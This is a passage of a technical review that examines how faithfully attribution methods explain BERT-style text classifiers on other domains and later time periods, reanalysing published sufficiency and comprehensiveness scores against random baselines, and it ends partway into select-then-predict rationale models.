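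Normalising helps with some comparisons. In FEVER, removing the evidence for "refutes" affected RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, much more than removing the evidence for "supports". The gap largely disappeared after normalisation, which suggests it came from the model's preference for one label. But normalisation becomes unstable when the null difference is small. If the model scores a text 0.95 and the empty input 0.93, a drop of 0.01 counts as a comprehensiveness of 0.5. If the empty input scores at least as high as the text, the formula divides by zero and the program needs a special rule.

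Replacing negative differences with zero can also raise comprehensiveness when the deleted words are unimportant. Suppose removing such words raises confidence by 0.05 in half of the texts and lowers it by 0.05 in the other half. The average change is zero, but Comp counts only the falls and averages 0.025. A classifier that responds more erratically to deletions will therefore tend to give every explanation method a higher comprehensiveness, including a random one.

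Carton and colleagues warned against carelessly comparing the scores across models. They found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness could keep fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled, so even two versions of one model with the same accuracy might have different scores.

### Six collections of reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras used the normalised scores to test whether explanations stay faithful on text from another domain. They fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each of six collections of reviews. Three have positive and negative labels: sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and restaurant reviews (Yelp). The other three are Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry items and musical instruments, which also have a neutral label.

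They tested each model, without retraining, on held-out reviews from its own collection and from the other two in its group, which gives 12 transfers to another domain. Within each comparison the model is fixed and only the text changes, as in a test of a frozen classifier on a later period.

For every test set they ranked the tokens by attention, scaled attention, InputXGrad, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, and at random. They averaged the scores for rationales of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. (The published averages also appear to include a zero for a rationale of no tokens, as in DeYoung and colleagues' formula. This lowers every average by a fifth but does not affect the ratio between two of them.)

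They expected faithfulness to decline on other domains, as accuracy does. Macro F1 was lower in all 12 transfers. The Yelp model's fell from 96.9 on Yelp to 86.8 on SST, but its sufficiency with scaled attention rose from 0.32 to 0.45, and its comprehensiveness with DeepLift rose from 0.16 to 0.21.

In the published figures, five methods and 12 transfers give 60 comparisons for each score. Comprehensiveness is higher on the other domain in 41 of them, and sufficiency in 21. For randomly ordered tokens, comprehensiveness rose in 10 of the 12 transfers. A random choice of words cannot have become a better explanation, so at least part of the rise must come from the model's response to deletion.

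Some methods scored no higher than random importances. When the musical-instruments model read pantry reviews, random importances had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, InputXGrad also had 0.27, DeepLift had 0.25 and attention had 0.22. This also happened when models read reviews from the domain they were trained on. For the digital-music model, DeepLift scored 0.10 and random importances scored 0.13. For the instruments model, removing the 2% of tokens with the most attention had less effect than removing 2% at random, with scores of 0.05 and 0.16. Scaled attention, by contrast, scored higher than random importances and every other method on all 18 test sets.

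Chrysostomou and Aletras called the rises misleading but did not isolate a cause. One possible cause is lower confidence, because the function that converts a classifier's internal score z into a probability is flat near its ends and steep in the middle. Suppose a word adds 2 to z. If z is 3 for the full text, removing the word lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.73, a fall of 0.22. If z is 1, removing it lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, a fall of 0.46. The word adds the same amount to z in both texts, but its comprehensiveness roughly doubles. Normalising does not correct this. If the empty input has a probability of 0.50, the normalised score rises from 0.49 to its maximum of 1.

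Whether this explains the rises depends on how confident BERT was on each test set, which the study reports only indirectly, through calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy). For the Yelp model, this error rose from 2.2 on Yelp to 8.5 on SST, and random comprehensiveness also rose. For the IMDB model, the error fell from 4.7 on IMDB to 0.9 on Yelp, but random comprehensiveness still rose, from 0.16 to 0.21, so worse calibration cannot be the whole explanation.

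The original expectation may still be right. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) evaluated methods without deleting words, by checking whether each method gave similar scores to matching words in a sentence and its translation. Across seven languages, agreement was higher where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83, although words may also be harder to match in the languages the model handles worst.

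### Comparing each method with random importances

Chrysostomou and Aletras recommended using a method on another domain only if it scores above a random baseline, and suggested that a larger deviation from the baseline means a more faithful explanation. DeYoung and colleagues had reported random scores for reference, but the recommendation makes the comparison part of the test.

A simple way to express the deviation is the random-baseline ratio, which is the method's score divided by the random score, so 1.0 means no better than random. For the digital-music model, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rises from 0.32 on digital music to 0.46 on pantry reviews, but the random score also rises, from 0.13 to 0.21, so the ratio falls from about 2.5 to 2.2. The ratio also falls at each of the separately published lengths, from 2.8 to 2.4 for 2% of the tokens, from 3.1 to 2.5 for 10%, and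 from 2.9 to 2.3 for 20%.

The table gives the comprehensiveness of scaled attention, the random score and their ratio for all six models.

| Trained on | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.39 / 0.19 = 2.1 | IMDB: 0.54 / 0.23 = 2.3; Yelp: 0.48 / 0.21 = 2.3 |
| IMDB | 0.48 / 0.16 = 3.0 | SST: 0.46 / 0.27 = 1.7; Yelp: 0.45 / 0.21 = 2.1 |
| Yelp | 0.20 / 0.12 = 1.7 | SST: 0.24 / 0.17 = 1.4; IMDB: 0.34 / 0.19 = 1.8 |
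| Digital music | 0.32 / 0.13 = 2.5 | Instruments: 0.47 / 0.19 = 2.5; pantry: 0.46 / 0.21 = 2.2 |
| Pantry | 0.42 / 0.20 = 2.1 | Digital music: 0.41 / 0.19 = 2.2; instruments: 0.52 / 0.24 = 2.2 |
| Instruments | 0.52 / 0.26 = 2.0 | Digital music: 0.46 / 0.23 = 2.0; pantry: 0.51 / 0.27 = 1.9 |

The IMDB model's raw comprehensiveness is nearly the same on SST (0.46) as on IMDB (0.48), but its ratio to the score for random deletions falls from 3.0 on IMDB to 1.7 on SST, because random deletions do far more damage to the SST sentences. With the SST model, however, scaled attention does better on other domains than on SST, even relative to random deletions.

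Across all five methods, the ratio for comprehensiveness fell in 39 of the 60 comparisons, although the score rose in 41. The contrast is clearest for Integrated Gradients, whose score rose in 8 of 12 transfers while its ratio fell in 10. Many of the falls in the ratio are small, and some could be due to rounding in the published figures. For example, the rounded figures for scaled attention on the Yelp model's own domain are consistent with any ratio from about 1.6 to 1.8. Still, the ratios are closer than the scores to what Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected.

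The ratio cancels any factor that multiplies the effects of all deletions equally. On a single text, it also removes the null difference from comprehensiveness, because both scores have the same denominator. Suppose that removing two random words, instead of the rationale, lowers confidence by 0.15 on the earlier review in the worked example and by 0.12 on the later one. With or without normalisation, the ratio then falls from 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.7 for the earlier review to 0.25 / 0.12 = 2.1 for the later one, whereas the normalised score rose from 0.67 to 0.71. For sufficiency, the denominators also cancel, but the ratio still depends on the empty-input probability, which remains in both numerators.

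### Ratio or difference

Chrysostomou and Aletras did not define a ratio, and their word "deviation" could equally mean a difference. The choice matters because, in the digital-music example, the difference between scaled attention and random rises from 0.19 to 0.25 while the ratio falls.

Which one is right depends on how the new domain changed the scores, and the published averages are not enough to determine that. If it multiplied the effect of every deletion by about 1.6, as the rise in the random score from 0.13 to 0.21 would suggest, an equally faithful method would have gone from 0.32 to 0.52, and the actual score of 0.46 would be a decline. If it instead added 0.08 to every score, for instance through the erratic responses that Comp counts only in one direction, an equally faithful method would have reached 0.40, and 0.46 would be an improvement.

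In other cases, the ratio and the difference support the same conclusion. When the Yelp model was tested on SST, the sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.32 to 0.45, but the random score rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The ratio fell from 1.4 to 1.1 and the difference from 0.09 to 0.04, so scaled attention lost most of its advantage over random by either measure. Reporting both scores alongside the ratio lets readers check whether a conclusion depends on using the ratio rather than the difference.

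### What a random baseline cannot correct

A ratio can change even if the explanations are perfect in both periods. Assume that the effects of words add up, and that one word in a ten-word review carries all the evidence for the label. Removing the best two words then removes all the evidence. Two random words include the important one a fifth of the time, so removing them removes 20% of the evidence on average, and the ratio is 5. In another ten-word review, five words carry equal shares of the evidence. Removing the best two removes 40% of it, removing two random words still removes 20% on average, and the ratio is 2.

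No attribution method could have improved on either ranking. If later reviews spread their evidence over more words, the ratio will fall even though the method is no less faithful. Comparing the method with the best possible rationale, as well as with a random one, would reveal this. A program can find the best pair of words in a ten-word review by trying all 45 pairs, but long reviews have far too many combinations to try.

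The words that models rely on change between domains. Chrysostomou and Aletras compared models on the review "Delicious and at a good price. would recommend". According to scaled attention, the model trained on pantry reviews relied on "delicious", while the digital-music and instruments models put more weight on "good" and "would recommend". A music model may have learned no equivalent of "delicious" and have to combine several less predictive words.

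Text length also complicates this study. The average test text has 17 tokens in SST, 153 in Yelp and 247 in IMDB. The Amazon averages are 24 for pantry items, 38 for digital music and 65 for instruments. On average, 2% of an IMDB review is about five tokens, but 2% of an SST sentence is less than one token, so it has to be rounded.

The results for scaled attention closely follow these lengths. Its comprehensiveness ratio rose or stayed level in all six transfers to longer reviews, and fell or stayed level in all six transfers to shorter ones. Its sufficiency ratio follows the same pattern apart from one negligible rise, and so does the comprehensiveness ratio of plain attention. Longer reviews may contain proportionately more words with no bearing on the label, which would give a good ranking more opportunity to beat a random one. However, Integrated Gradients does not fit the pattern, since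 its ratio for the SST model fell on both collections of longer reviews.

The twelve transfers are not independent tests because they reuse the same six collections, which also differ in more than length. Still, the pattern makes it hard to attribute the changes in scaled attention to unfamiliar language alone. Reviews from the same website in successive years may differ less in length than SST and IMDB do. A study of later periods can check whether the changes persist among texts of similar length.

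The random baseline also deletes words, leaving text that hardly resembles anything in the classifier's training data. Comparing against it therefore cannot establish whether deletion is a valid test of faithfulness.

### SHAP and attention on film reviews and hate speech

In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (July 2026), Firmawan and Darnoto concluded that SHAP is more faithful than attention and that explanations become less consistent when the domain changes. They compared explanations for BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on film reviews from IMDb and on Twitter posts labelled for hate speech.

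Their version of SHAP estimates a word's contribution by masking parts of the text, so unlike GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP, it does not need gradients or internal values. For attention, they averaged the last layer's sets of weights. They masked the one, three or five highest-scoring tokens in each of 200 test texts per dataset and measured the average absolute change in the model's confidence.

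SHAP had a larger effect than attention in all 24 comparisons. For BERT on film reviews, masking the top token changed confidence by 18.4 percentage points with SHAP and 11.3 with attention. For DeBERTa with five tokens masked, the changes were 49.3 and 33.2 points on film reviews, and 39.8 and 25.1 points on hate speech. Each score was lower on hate speech than on film reviews.

However, Firmawan and Darnoto's design does not support a conclusion about domain shift, because they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on film reviews and on hate speech, and tested each copy only on the dataset it was trained on. The lower scores therefore come from different models doing a different task, and the study has no random baseline to help separate the effects of the explanation methods from those of the models. The proportion of text masked also differs, since five tokens are about 2% of an average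 film review (231 tokens) but 24% of an average post (21 tokens).

The only texts given to both sets of models were 50 neutral sentences, which Firmawan and Darnoto wrote themselves. They describe their consistency measure as the correlation between the SHAP and attention rankings. That would give one value per model, but they report two. For BERT, for example, they report 0.61 for SHAP and 0.44 for attention. These values may instead compare the film-review model with the hate-speech model. If so, they would measure whether the two models rely on the same words, and the rankings could disagree even if each explanation were perfectly faithful to its own model.

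The hate-speech classifiers also have problems. Only 5.8% of the posts are hate speech, so labelling every post as harmless would give an accuracy of 94.2%, higher than any of the four models, which score between 85.1% and 91.3%. With this balance of labels, a model with 91.3% accuracy could reach a macro F1 of at most about 76, even if it found every hateful post, because its false alarms would outnumber its correct detections. The reported macro F1 is 89.8. Either the test set had a different balance from the one described, or some of the figures are wrong.

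In Firmawan and Darnoto's study, SHAP scored higher than attention, as LIME, which also perturbs the input, usually did in DeYoung and colleagues' work. The test somewhat favours SHAP and LIME, because they estimate the effects of removing or masking words and the test then removes or masks words. Firmawan and Darnoto also used a single random seed. Their study is modest evidence that SHAP finds influential words better than last-layer attention on text like the training data, and it gives no reason to expect either method to become more or less faithful as the text changes.

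## The 2022 test of eight attribution methods on later periods

News stories or reviews from one source in successive years differ in fewer ways than film reviews and restaurant reviews do, so they make a cleaner test of how changes in text affect explanations. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on six datasets of dated English text and explained its predictions on test sets from the training period and from two later periods. They expected faithfulness to fall along with accuracy. On five of the datasets, most faithfulness scores changed little, even where macro F1 fell by 11 points. On the sixth, the best method's advantage over a random baseline almost disappeared, although accuracy held steady.

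### Six datasets, cut by date

AGNews contains news articles on four topics (business, sport, science and technology, and world news). X-FACT contains short statements, which the classifier rates on a scale from true to false. FactCheck contains stories that may be misinformation, and the classifier decides whether each one is truthful. The other three datasets contain reviews of digital music on Amazon, pantry items on Amazon, and restaurants on Yelp, all sources that Chrysostomou and Aletras also used.

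Zhao and colleagues give Yelp two labels in their text but five in their data table. Five is more likely, because BERT's macro F1 on Yelp is only about 60, whereas Chrysostomou and Aletras obtained 96.9 with two labels. Zhao and colleagues also give two different label counts for X-FACT, five and six.

| Dataset | Training texts | Same-period test | First later test (Asy1) | Second later test (Asy2) |
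|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | Aug 2004 – Dec 2006: 9,358 | 9,358 | Jan – Dec 2007: 9,358 | Jan – Feb 2008: 9,358 |
| X-FACT | Apr 1995 – Aug 2016: 7,232 | 1,204 | Aug 2016 – Sep 2017: 1,205 | Sep 2017 – Nov 2018: 1,204 |
| FactCheck | Sep 1995 – May 2019: 7,446 | 1,241 | May 2019 – May 2020: 1,368 | May 2020 – Jul 2021: 1,368 |
| Digital music | Aug 1998 – May 2016: 101,774 | 16,963 | May – Dec 2016: 16,962 | Dec 2016 – Sep 2018: 16,962 |
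| Pantry | Apr 2006 – Jul 2017: 82,566 | 13,762 | Jul 2017 – Jan 2018: 13,761 | Jan – Oct 2018: 13,761 |
| Yelp | Feb 2005 – Dec 2018: 8,540 | 1,708 | Jan 2019 – Dec 2020: 1,708 | Jan 2021 – Jan 2022: 1,708 |

For X-FACT, FactCheck and the two Amazon collections, the researchers sorted the texts by date. The earliest 80% supplied the training data and the same-period test set, and the next two 10% portions became the later test sets, Asy1 and Asy2. For AGNews and Yelp, they drew the same number of texts from each calendar year and set the latest years aside for the later tests.

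Equal yearly quotas stop busy years from dominating, but they give too much weight to an incomplete final year. The Yelp data end on 19 January 2022 and the median date in Asy2 is 1 January 2022, so about half of that test set comes from less than three weeks. Asy2 for AGNews covers only 50 days, so a few ongoing news stories could make up much of it.

The training texts are also older than the cut-off dates suggest. The median FactCheck training story dates from April 2016, three years before the cut. The gap between the median training text and the median Asy2 text is 1.8 years for pantry reviews, 2.9 for digital music, 3.0 for AGNews, 4.5 for FactCheck, 5.7 for X-FACT and 10 for Yelp.

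Zhao and colleagues trained BERT-base five times on each dataset with different random seeds. They ranked the tokens of every test text with each of the eight attribution methods. They then averaged the normalised scores over the four rationale lengths that Chrysostomou and Aletras used, and reported the results as random-baseline ratios. They also trained models on an "original" split of each dataset, in which the training and test texts both span all the years.

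### Why they expected faithfulness to fall

They reasoned that a well-calibrated classifier that becomes less accurate should also become less confident. They therefore expected both faithfulness scores to fall, because the scores depend on the classifier's confidence.

The first step assumes that the classifier stays calibrated on later text, but Zhao and colleagues did not report calibration for any period. Chrysostomou and Aletras reported it for the same kind of BERT model on other domains. Calibration error rose in 8 of their 12 transfers between domains and fell in 4. It rose most for the model trained on Yelp, from 2.2 percentage points on Yelp to 8.5 on SST and 7.9 on IMDB, and the standard deviation between training runs was at most 0.9.

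The calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so an error of 8.5 points on SST allows a wide range of average confidence. On these balanced test sets, accuracy should be close to macro F1, which was 96.9 on Yelp and 86.8 on SST. The model's average confidence was therefore roughly between 94.7% and 99.1% on Yelp and between 78.3% and 95.3% on SST, which means it may have dropped by about 20 points or hardly at all.

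The passage of time may not affect calibration in the same way as a change of domain. The only temporal evidence here comes from outside text classification. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks and found that calibration error did not grow steadily as the test day moved further from the training data, contrary to its hypothesis. With one training cut-off, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two test days and too many on the fourth. With a cut-off one day later, the models no longer shared this reversal. A few days of click data are weak evidence about years of reviews, but they give no reason to assume that calibration is stable over time.

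The second step is doubtful even if calibration holds. As in the example with the function σ, removing the same word can lower a classifier's probability by more when the classifier starts out less confident. A general loss of confidence could also lower every raw score while leaving every ratio unchanged. The hypothesis is about raw scores, so stable ratios do not refute it.

### Accuracy and faithfulness by period

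The table gives macro F1 and the random-baseline ratios for one method from each family: scaled attention, Integrated Gradients (IG) and LIME.

| Test set | Macro F1 | Scaled attention: sufficiency | Scaled attention: comprehensiveness | IG: sufficiency | IG: comprehensiveness | LIME: sufficiency | LIME: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, same period | 89.1 | 1.51 | 2.95 | 1.31 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
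| AGNews, Asy1 | 87.5 | 1.48 | 2.96 | 1.29 | 1.97 | 1.06 | 1.43 |
| AGNews, Asy2 | 85.5 | 1.49 | 3.08 | 1.25 | 1.99 | 1.02 | 1.38 |
| X-FACT, same period | 38.2 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| X-FACT, Asy1 | 37.4 | 1.15 | 1.74 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| X-FACT, Asy2 | 38.2 | 1.14 | 1.58 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| FactCheck, same period | 71.1 | 2.80 | 2.85 | 1.48 | 1.96 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
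| FactCheck, Asy1 | 70.6 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| FactCheck, Asy2 | 73.5 | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Digital music, same period | 69.3 | 1.31 | 2.71 | 0.71 | 2.11 | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Digital music, Asy1 | 63.7 | 1.19 | 2.63 | 0.74 | 2.28 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| Digital music, Asy2 | 58.2 | 1.16 | 2.52 | 0.74 | 2.14 | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Pantry, same period | 69.6 | 2.18 | 2.14 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
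| Pantry, Asy1 | 68.2 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 1.73 | 1.55 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Pantry, Asy2 | 68.1 | 2.06 | 2.12 | 1.74 | 1.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Yelp, same period | 60.3 | 2.16 | 2.52 | 1.37 | 1.66 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Yelp, Asy1 | 59.2 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Yelp, Asy2 | 61.0 | 2.39 | 2.27 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The hypothesis is about what happens when accuracy falls, but accuracy clearly fell on only two of the six datasets. Macro F1 dropped by 11.1 points on digital music and 3.6 on AGNews between the same-period set and Asy2. It dropped by 1.5 on pantry reviews, no more than the standard deviation between training runs, and was level or higher on the other three datasets. The age of the training data does not predict the size of the drop. Yelp has the widest gap, about ten years, and BERT did slightly better on its Asy2 set than on its same-period set.

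Digital music comes closest to the expected pattern. As F1 falls from 69.3 to 58.2, the sufficiency ratio of scaled attention falls from 1.31 to 1.16 and its comprehensiveness ratio from 2.71 to 2.52. But both ratios for Integrated Gradients end slightly higher than they began. On AGNews, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rises from 2.95 to 3.08 while accuracy declines.

On Yelp, scaled attention's explanations became more faithful by sufficiency, which rises from 2.16 to 2.39, but less faithful by comprehensiveness, which falls from 2.52 to 2.27. This could happen if the later reviews contain more redundant evidence, as in the comment with two personal attacks. A change in the classifier's confidence may also have contributed, since it can affect the sufficiency ratio.

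Zhao and colleagues looked for methods whose sufficiency fell along with F1 on AGNews and the two Amazon collections. They named five cases: InputXGrad on AGNews, and attention and scaled attention on both Amazon collections. Their published ratios show three more, Integrated Gradients on AGNews and DeepLift and DeepLiftSHAP on pantry reviews. In total, sufficiency falls at both steps in 8 of 24 cases and rises at both in 5. Comprehensiveness falls at both steps in 8 cases and rises at both in 2.

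The sufficiency results are similar when all six datasets are included, with 24 of the 48 ratios lower in Asy2 than in the same-period set, 20 higher and 4 unchanged. Comprehensiveness declines more often, with 35 ratios lower and 13 higher. Most of the changes are small, and without FactCheck, 65 of the remaining 80 changes across both scores are 0.10 or less.

### Attention, gradients and LIME

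The next table separates FactCheck from the other five datasets. The first two columns of figures average the ratios over those five. Each cell gives the ratio for the same-period set, then the ratio for Asy2.

| Method | Sufficiency, five datasets | Comprehensiveness, five datasets | Sufficiency, FactCheck | Comprehensiveness, FactCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 1.66 → 1.65 | 2.39 → 2.31 | 2.80 → 1.26 | 2.85 → 1.06 |
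| Attention | 1.36 → 1.33 | 1.71 → 1.65 | 2.40 → 1.13 | 2.67 → 1.18 |
| InputXGrad | 1.20 → 1.25 | 1.65 → 1.64 | 1.41 → 1.22 | 1.95 → 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 → 1.27 | 1.70 → 1.69 | 1.48 → 1.23 | 1.96 → 0.91 |
| DeepLift | 0.89 → 0.91 | 1.26 → 1.16 | 1.17 → 1.00 | 1.52 → 0.83 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 1.03 → 0.96 | 1.08 → 0.98 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.90 | 1.13 → 1.08 | 1.16 → 1.04 |
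| LIME | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.06 → 1.24 | 0.96 → 1.00 |

Outside FactCheck, the choice of method matters far more than the period. Scaled attention's comprehensiveness is more than twice LIME's in both columns, while no method's average changes by more than about 0.1 between periods. Methods that did well on old text usually did well on new text too.

Scaled attention, which multiplies attention by its gradient, has the highest ratio in 33 of the 36 comparisons (six datasets, three test sets and two scores). All three exceptions are on FactCheck. The scaling helps in every period. It may also protect against drift, as one would expect if unfamiliar text receives attention weights that have little effect on the output, but the evidence on digital music is mixed. Comprehensiveness falls by 16% for attention and 7% for scaled attention, while sufficiency falls by 9% for attention and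 11% for scaled attention.

Among the gradient-based methods, InputXGrad beat random in 20 of the 24 ratios for later periods and Integrated Gradients in 19, and their scores rose and fell together on most datasets. InputXGrad, which relies on the gradient at a single point, did not lose more faithfulness than Integrated Gradients, so these datasets don't show that such a gradient is a poorer guide on unfamiliar text. DeepLift, which also avoids relying on a gradient at one point, as Integrated Gradients does, lost the most on digital music, where its comprehensiveness ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.10.

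GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP stay close to 1.0 in all periods, and so does LIME's average for comprehensiveness. This stability is not a reason to prefer them, because scores near 1.0 are no better than random, even on old text. Zhao and colleagues describe the references for the two SHAP methods only as a "baseline distribution" and do not give its dates, so readers cannot tell from the study how the age of the references affects the scores.

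LIME's results are surprising, because deletion tests tend to favour it and it did well in DeYoung and colleagues' work. Its sufficiency ratio on the two Amazon collections is below 0.6. Pure noise would score about 1.0, so LIME must have systematically selected words that preserve the prediction poorly on their own. The cause could be too few sampled copies combined with some other flaw, scores for the wrong label, or something about these very unbalanced collections. The published settings cover BERT's training but not LIME's sampling. The study therefore provides little evidence about how perturbation methods cope with later text.

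### The fall on FactCheck

On FactCheck, the sufficiency ratio of scaled attention falls from 2.80 on the same-period set to 1.15 in Asy1 and 1.26 in Asy2. Its comprehensiveness ratio falls from 2.85 to 0.99 and 1.06, so deleting its top words affects the prediction about as much as deleting random words. The classifier's macro F1 is 71.1, 70.6 and 73.5 on the three sets, so monitoring classification performance alone would not reveal the decline in faithfulness.

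These are the largest falls in the study, and they affect scaled attention, the method that Zhao and colleagues call the most robust. Scaled attention was the best method in every period on five datasets but lost nearly all of its advantage on the sixth, FactCheck. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this fall, and their own ratios for FactCheck contradict their statement that scaled attention beats the random baseline "by a large margin in all settings". The margin is also small for sufficiency on X-FACT, where the ratio is between 1.14 and 1.16.

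The other methods that had clearly beaten random on FactCheck also lost their advantage. In Asy1, comprehensiveness fell from 2.67 to 1.12 for attention, 1.95 to 1.10 for InputXGrad, 1.96 to 0.94 for Integrated Gradients and 1.52 to 0.84 for DeepLift. These methods calculate scores in very different ways, so it is more likely that something changed in the stories, or in how the classifier responds to missing words, than that each failed separately. Chance in the choice of stories is not a good explanation either, because each test set contains more than 1,200.

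A ratio near 1.0 can have several causes. Suppose that on the same-period set scaled attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.57 and random importances had 0.20, which would give the ratio of 2.85. If both scores were 0.20 on later stories, deleting the highest-ranked words would matter no more than deleting random words did before. If both were 0.57, deleting random words would have become as damaging as deleting the highest-ranked words used to be. The published table gives only ratios, so readers cannot tell which of these happened. It is also possible that the evidence in later stories was spread over more words, which would lower the ratio even for a perfect ranking.

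A second classifier, trained only on words selected by scaled attention, reproduced nearly all of BERT's FactCheck predictions in every period, which is one reason to doubt that the highlighted words had become useless.

The whole fall has happened by Asy1, which begins the day after the training data end, and sufficiency recovers slightly in Asy2, so the timing does not look like gradual drift. The median story in Asy1 dates from 18 November 2019, so more than half of that test set predates the pandemic, which makes the pandemic a weaker explanation. A change in the sources, length or labels of the stories around the cut-off could produce a sudden fall, but Zhao and colleagues do not report any of these by period.

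### What the word clouds can show

The words selected by scaled attention continued to work well as input for a second classifier. To look for reasons, Zhao and colleagues made word clouds of these rationales for FactCheck and Yelp. For FactCheck, the same-period rationales contain words like "web", "site" and "published", while those from Asy2 contain "video", "social" and "post". They interpret this difference as reflecting a change in how misinformation spreads.

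The Yelp word clouds change less. "Delicious", "nice" and "amazing" are prominent in both periods, but "experience" and "pretty" appear frequently only in Asy2. The researchers read reviews and found several in which these words describe the restaurant or the food. They concluded that recent reviewers pay more attention to the experience and the look of the place.

The clouds are evidence that the highlighted vocabulary changed, but they do not establish that the method adapted, because the vocabulary of the texts may have changed just as much. Suppose "video" accounts for 2 in every 1,000 words in the earlier stories and 6 in every 1,000 in the later ones. Rationales made of randomly chosen words would then contain "video" three times as often. It would be better to compare the proportion of occurrences of "video" that scaled attention puts in the rationale in each period.

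The classifier's weights are frozen, so it cannot have learned anything new about "pretty" from the later reviews. The word may be more common in them, or it may appear in contexts where the old weights give it more influence. A word cloud shows what the method highlighted, and a reader who finds the words sensible is judging plausibility. For FactCheck, the later cloud looks reasonable even though the same method's deletion scores are close to random.

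### Limits of a single cut

Zhao and colleagues used falling accuracy as their only sign of drift, so when the ratios stay level, it is hard to tell whether the explanations stayed faithful despite a change in the text or the text changed little. Pantry reviews are the clearest example, because the median text in Asy2 is less than two years newer than the median training text and F1 barely moved. Drift can be measured directly from the texts alone. Santosh and colleagues did this by comparing the vocabulary of human-rights judgments from different periods. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the test cases was 0.236 for the older half of the training data and 0.155 for the recent half. They caution that comparing vocabularies may underestimate drift, since it misses words that have changed their meaning.

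The researchers also gave no measure of spread for the ratios, although they trained five models per dataset and published standard deviations for F1. A change from 2.14 to 2.12 is probably noise, but readers cannot tell how large a change would have to be to count as more than noise.

The original split gives some indication of how much the ratios vary between models. On digital music, scaled attention has a sufficiency ratio of 3.19 and a comprehensiveness ratio of 1.61 for the model trained on the original split. The ratios are 1.31 and 2.71 for the chronologically trained model, tested on its own period. Chrysostomou and Aletras published scores for a third BERT model of digital-music reviews, which give ratios of about 1.6 and 2.5. These differences between models are much larger than the changes between periods within the chronological split.

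One possible cause is label imbalance. In the version that Chrysostomou and Aletras used, 94% of the digital-music test reviews were positive. A classifier trained on such data may label even an empty input positive with high confidence, which would make the normalised scores unstable for most reviews. Whatever the cause, the original split is a poor control for the effect of time because its model was trained on different data. Only comparisons within the chronological split keep the classifier fixed.

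The study is also limited to one model, BERT, and to English. Zhao and colleagues expect that some methods might behave differently in other languages.

The most serious limitation is that each dataset has only one cut-off date. Asy1 and Asy2 share the same training data and cut-off, so they are not independent tests. Asy2 is further from the cut-off than Asy1, but it also has its own events. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* raises the same problem for clicks, where a single cut-off makes it impossible to separate the effect of distance in time from the effect of the particular day.

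Results from Santosh and colleagues show that relying on one fixed cut can reverse a conclusion. On UK legislation with 18 subject labels, they compared ordinary fine-tuning with three training methods designed to ignore features tied to one period. With one fixed cut, all three methods beat ordinary fine-tuning, with macro F1 between 75.5 and 77.8 against 75.0. When they moved the cut forward two years at a time, retrained the models and averaged the results, all three did worse, scoring between 77.5 and 78.1 against 79.0. The differences are small relative to the reported standard deviations, so the misleading result from the fixed cut may be due as much to chance as to any particular event.

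*Building for Tomorrow* (2022) separates distance from date by averaging over many pairs of years. Its authors trained text classifiers on different years, tested them on different years, and averaged all the results with the same gap G:

P(G) = average of F1(i, j) over all pairs with j − i = G

Here i is the training year and j is the test year. The same design would work for faithfulness if each model's ratio on year j were compared with its ratio on year i, which keeps the classifier fixed within each comparison.

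For FactCheck, even one earlier training cutoff would help show why the ratios fall. A researcher could train on stories up to the end of 2016 and compute the ratios for each later year. If they fell to about 1.0 in 2017, distance from the training data would be the likely cause. If they stayed above that level through 2018 and dropped sharply in the middle of 2019, the cause would more likely be something about the stories from 2019 onwards.

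## Models that predict from selected words, tested on later periods

In a select-then-predict model, a selector picks some of the words in a text and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone, so the selected words serve as the rationale. Zhao and colleagues tested three of these models, HardKUMA, SPECTRA and FRESH, on the same datasets and periods as the eight attribution methods, and concluded that the models are mostly robust to changes over time. Most held up about as well as classifiers that read the whole text, but several had already failed on text from the training period. Accuracy is also weak evidence of why a selector chose its words.

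### Learning which words to keep

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a classifier together. For the word in position t, the selector computes a probability of keeping it, then draws z_t = 1 (keep) or z_t = 0 (drop). Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training lowers the average of

cost(z) = error(z) + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

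Here error(z) measures the difference between the correct label and the prediction made using the kept words. The second term penalises long selections, and the third penalises gaps, so the selector tends to keep short phrases.

Neural networks learn by small adjustments, but a word is either in or out. Most texts also have far too many possible selections to try them all. Lei and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient from random samples, a technique called REINFORCE:

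gradient = average over sampled z of cost(z) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

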